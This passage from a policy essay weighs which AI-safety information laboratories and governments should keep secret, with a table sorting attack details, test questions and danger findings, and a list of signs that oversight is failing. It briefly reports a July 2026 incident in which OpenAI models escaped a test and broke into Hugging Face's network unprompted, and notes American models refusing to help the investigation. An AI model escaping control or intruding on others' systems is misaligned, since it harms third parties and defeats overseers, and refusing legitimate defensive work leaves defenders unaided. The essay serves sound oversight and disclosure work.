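The opposing argument is that publishing the criteria would show adversaries what the government checks and what it doesn't. The Next Web calls this a real argument that the critics haven't answered. It applies strongly to test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but much less to a document that, if the leaks are accurate, doesn't define its main terms. Because the two arguments mostly concern different information, a laboratory can sort that information by who could use it.

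| Information | What an attacker gains | What outsiders lose if it stays secret | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working attack | A weapon | Little, if the people who can fix the flaw have it | Secret until they have fixed it |
| Test questions and exact thresholds | A way to prepare for the tests | The chance to find bad tests | Secret, but open to cleared outside evaluators |
| The conclusion that a model is dangerous | A reason to steal it | Time to prepare | Public after a short review |
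| Who decides, by what law, and how to appeal | Almost nothing | Any means of detecting abuse | Public from the start |
| Names of early users | Some new targets | Evidence of favouritism | Criteria and numbers public, names open to Congress |

Accident reports are the hardest cases. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's network without being instructed to. The senators knew enough about it to add that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate, because American models kept refusing to help. That detail is of little use to an attacker, but developers can learn from it that their safeguards are hindering defenders. If the models had escaped from a government core, officials could have classified the whole incident.

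Publishing an account of how a model escaped might help someone else's model do the same. The laboratory could disclose within days what happened and who was harmed, and publish the method once it had repaired the weakness. The senators similarly asked officials for an unclassified response with a classified annex if necessary, although unclassified documents aren't automatically public. When details must stay secret, people outside the executive branch should still be able to read them.

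### Signs that oversight is failing

A laboratory's board or a congressional committee could look for these warning signs:

- Staff need a manager's permission to raise a concern outside their compartment.
- Evaluators receive results without learning how many tests the laboratory ran or who chose the ones they saw.
- The dissent channel has had no cases for a year, or people who used it have lost access to their projects.
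- Nobody has ever paused a run, even by mistake.
- The board first hears of a large training run after it has begun.
- Auditors wait weeks to enter a compartment that its own staff can enter the same day.
- Reviewers clear flattering results faster than unflattering ones.
- Officials classify a rule only after someone has asked to see it.
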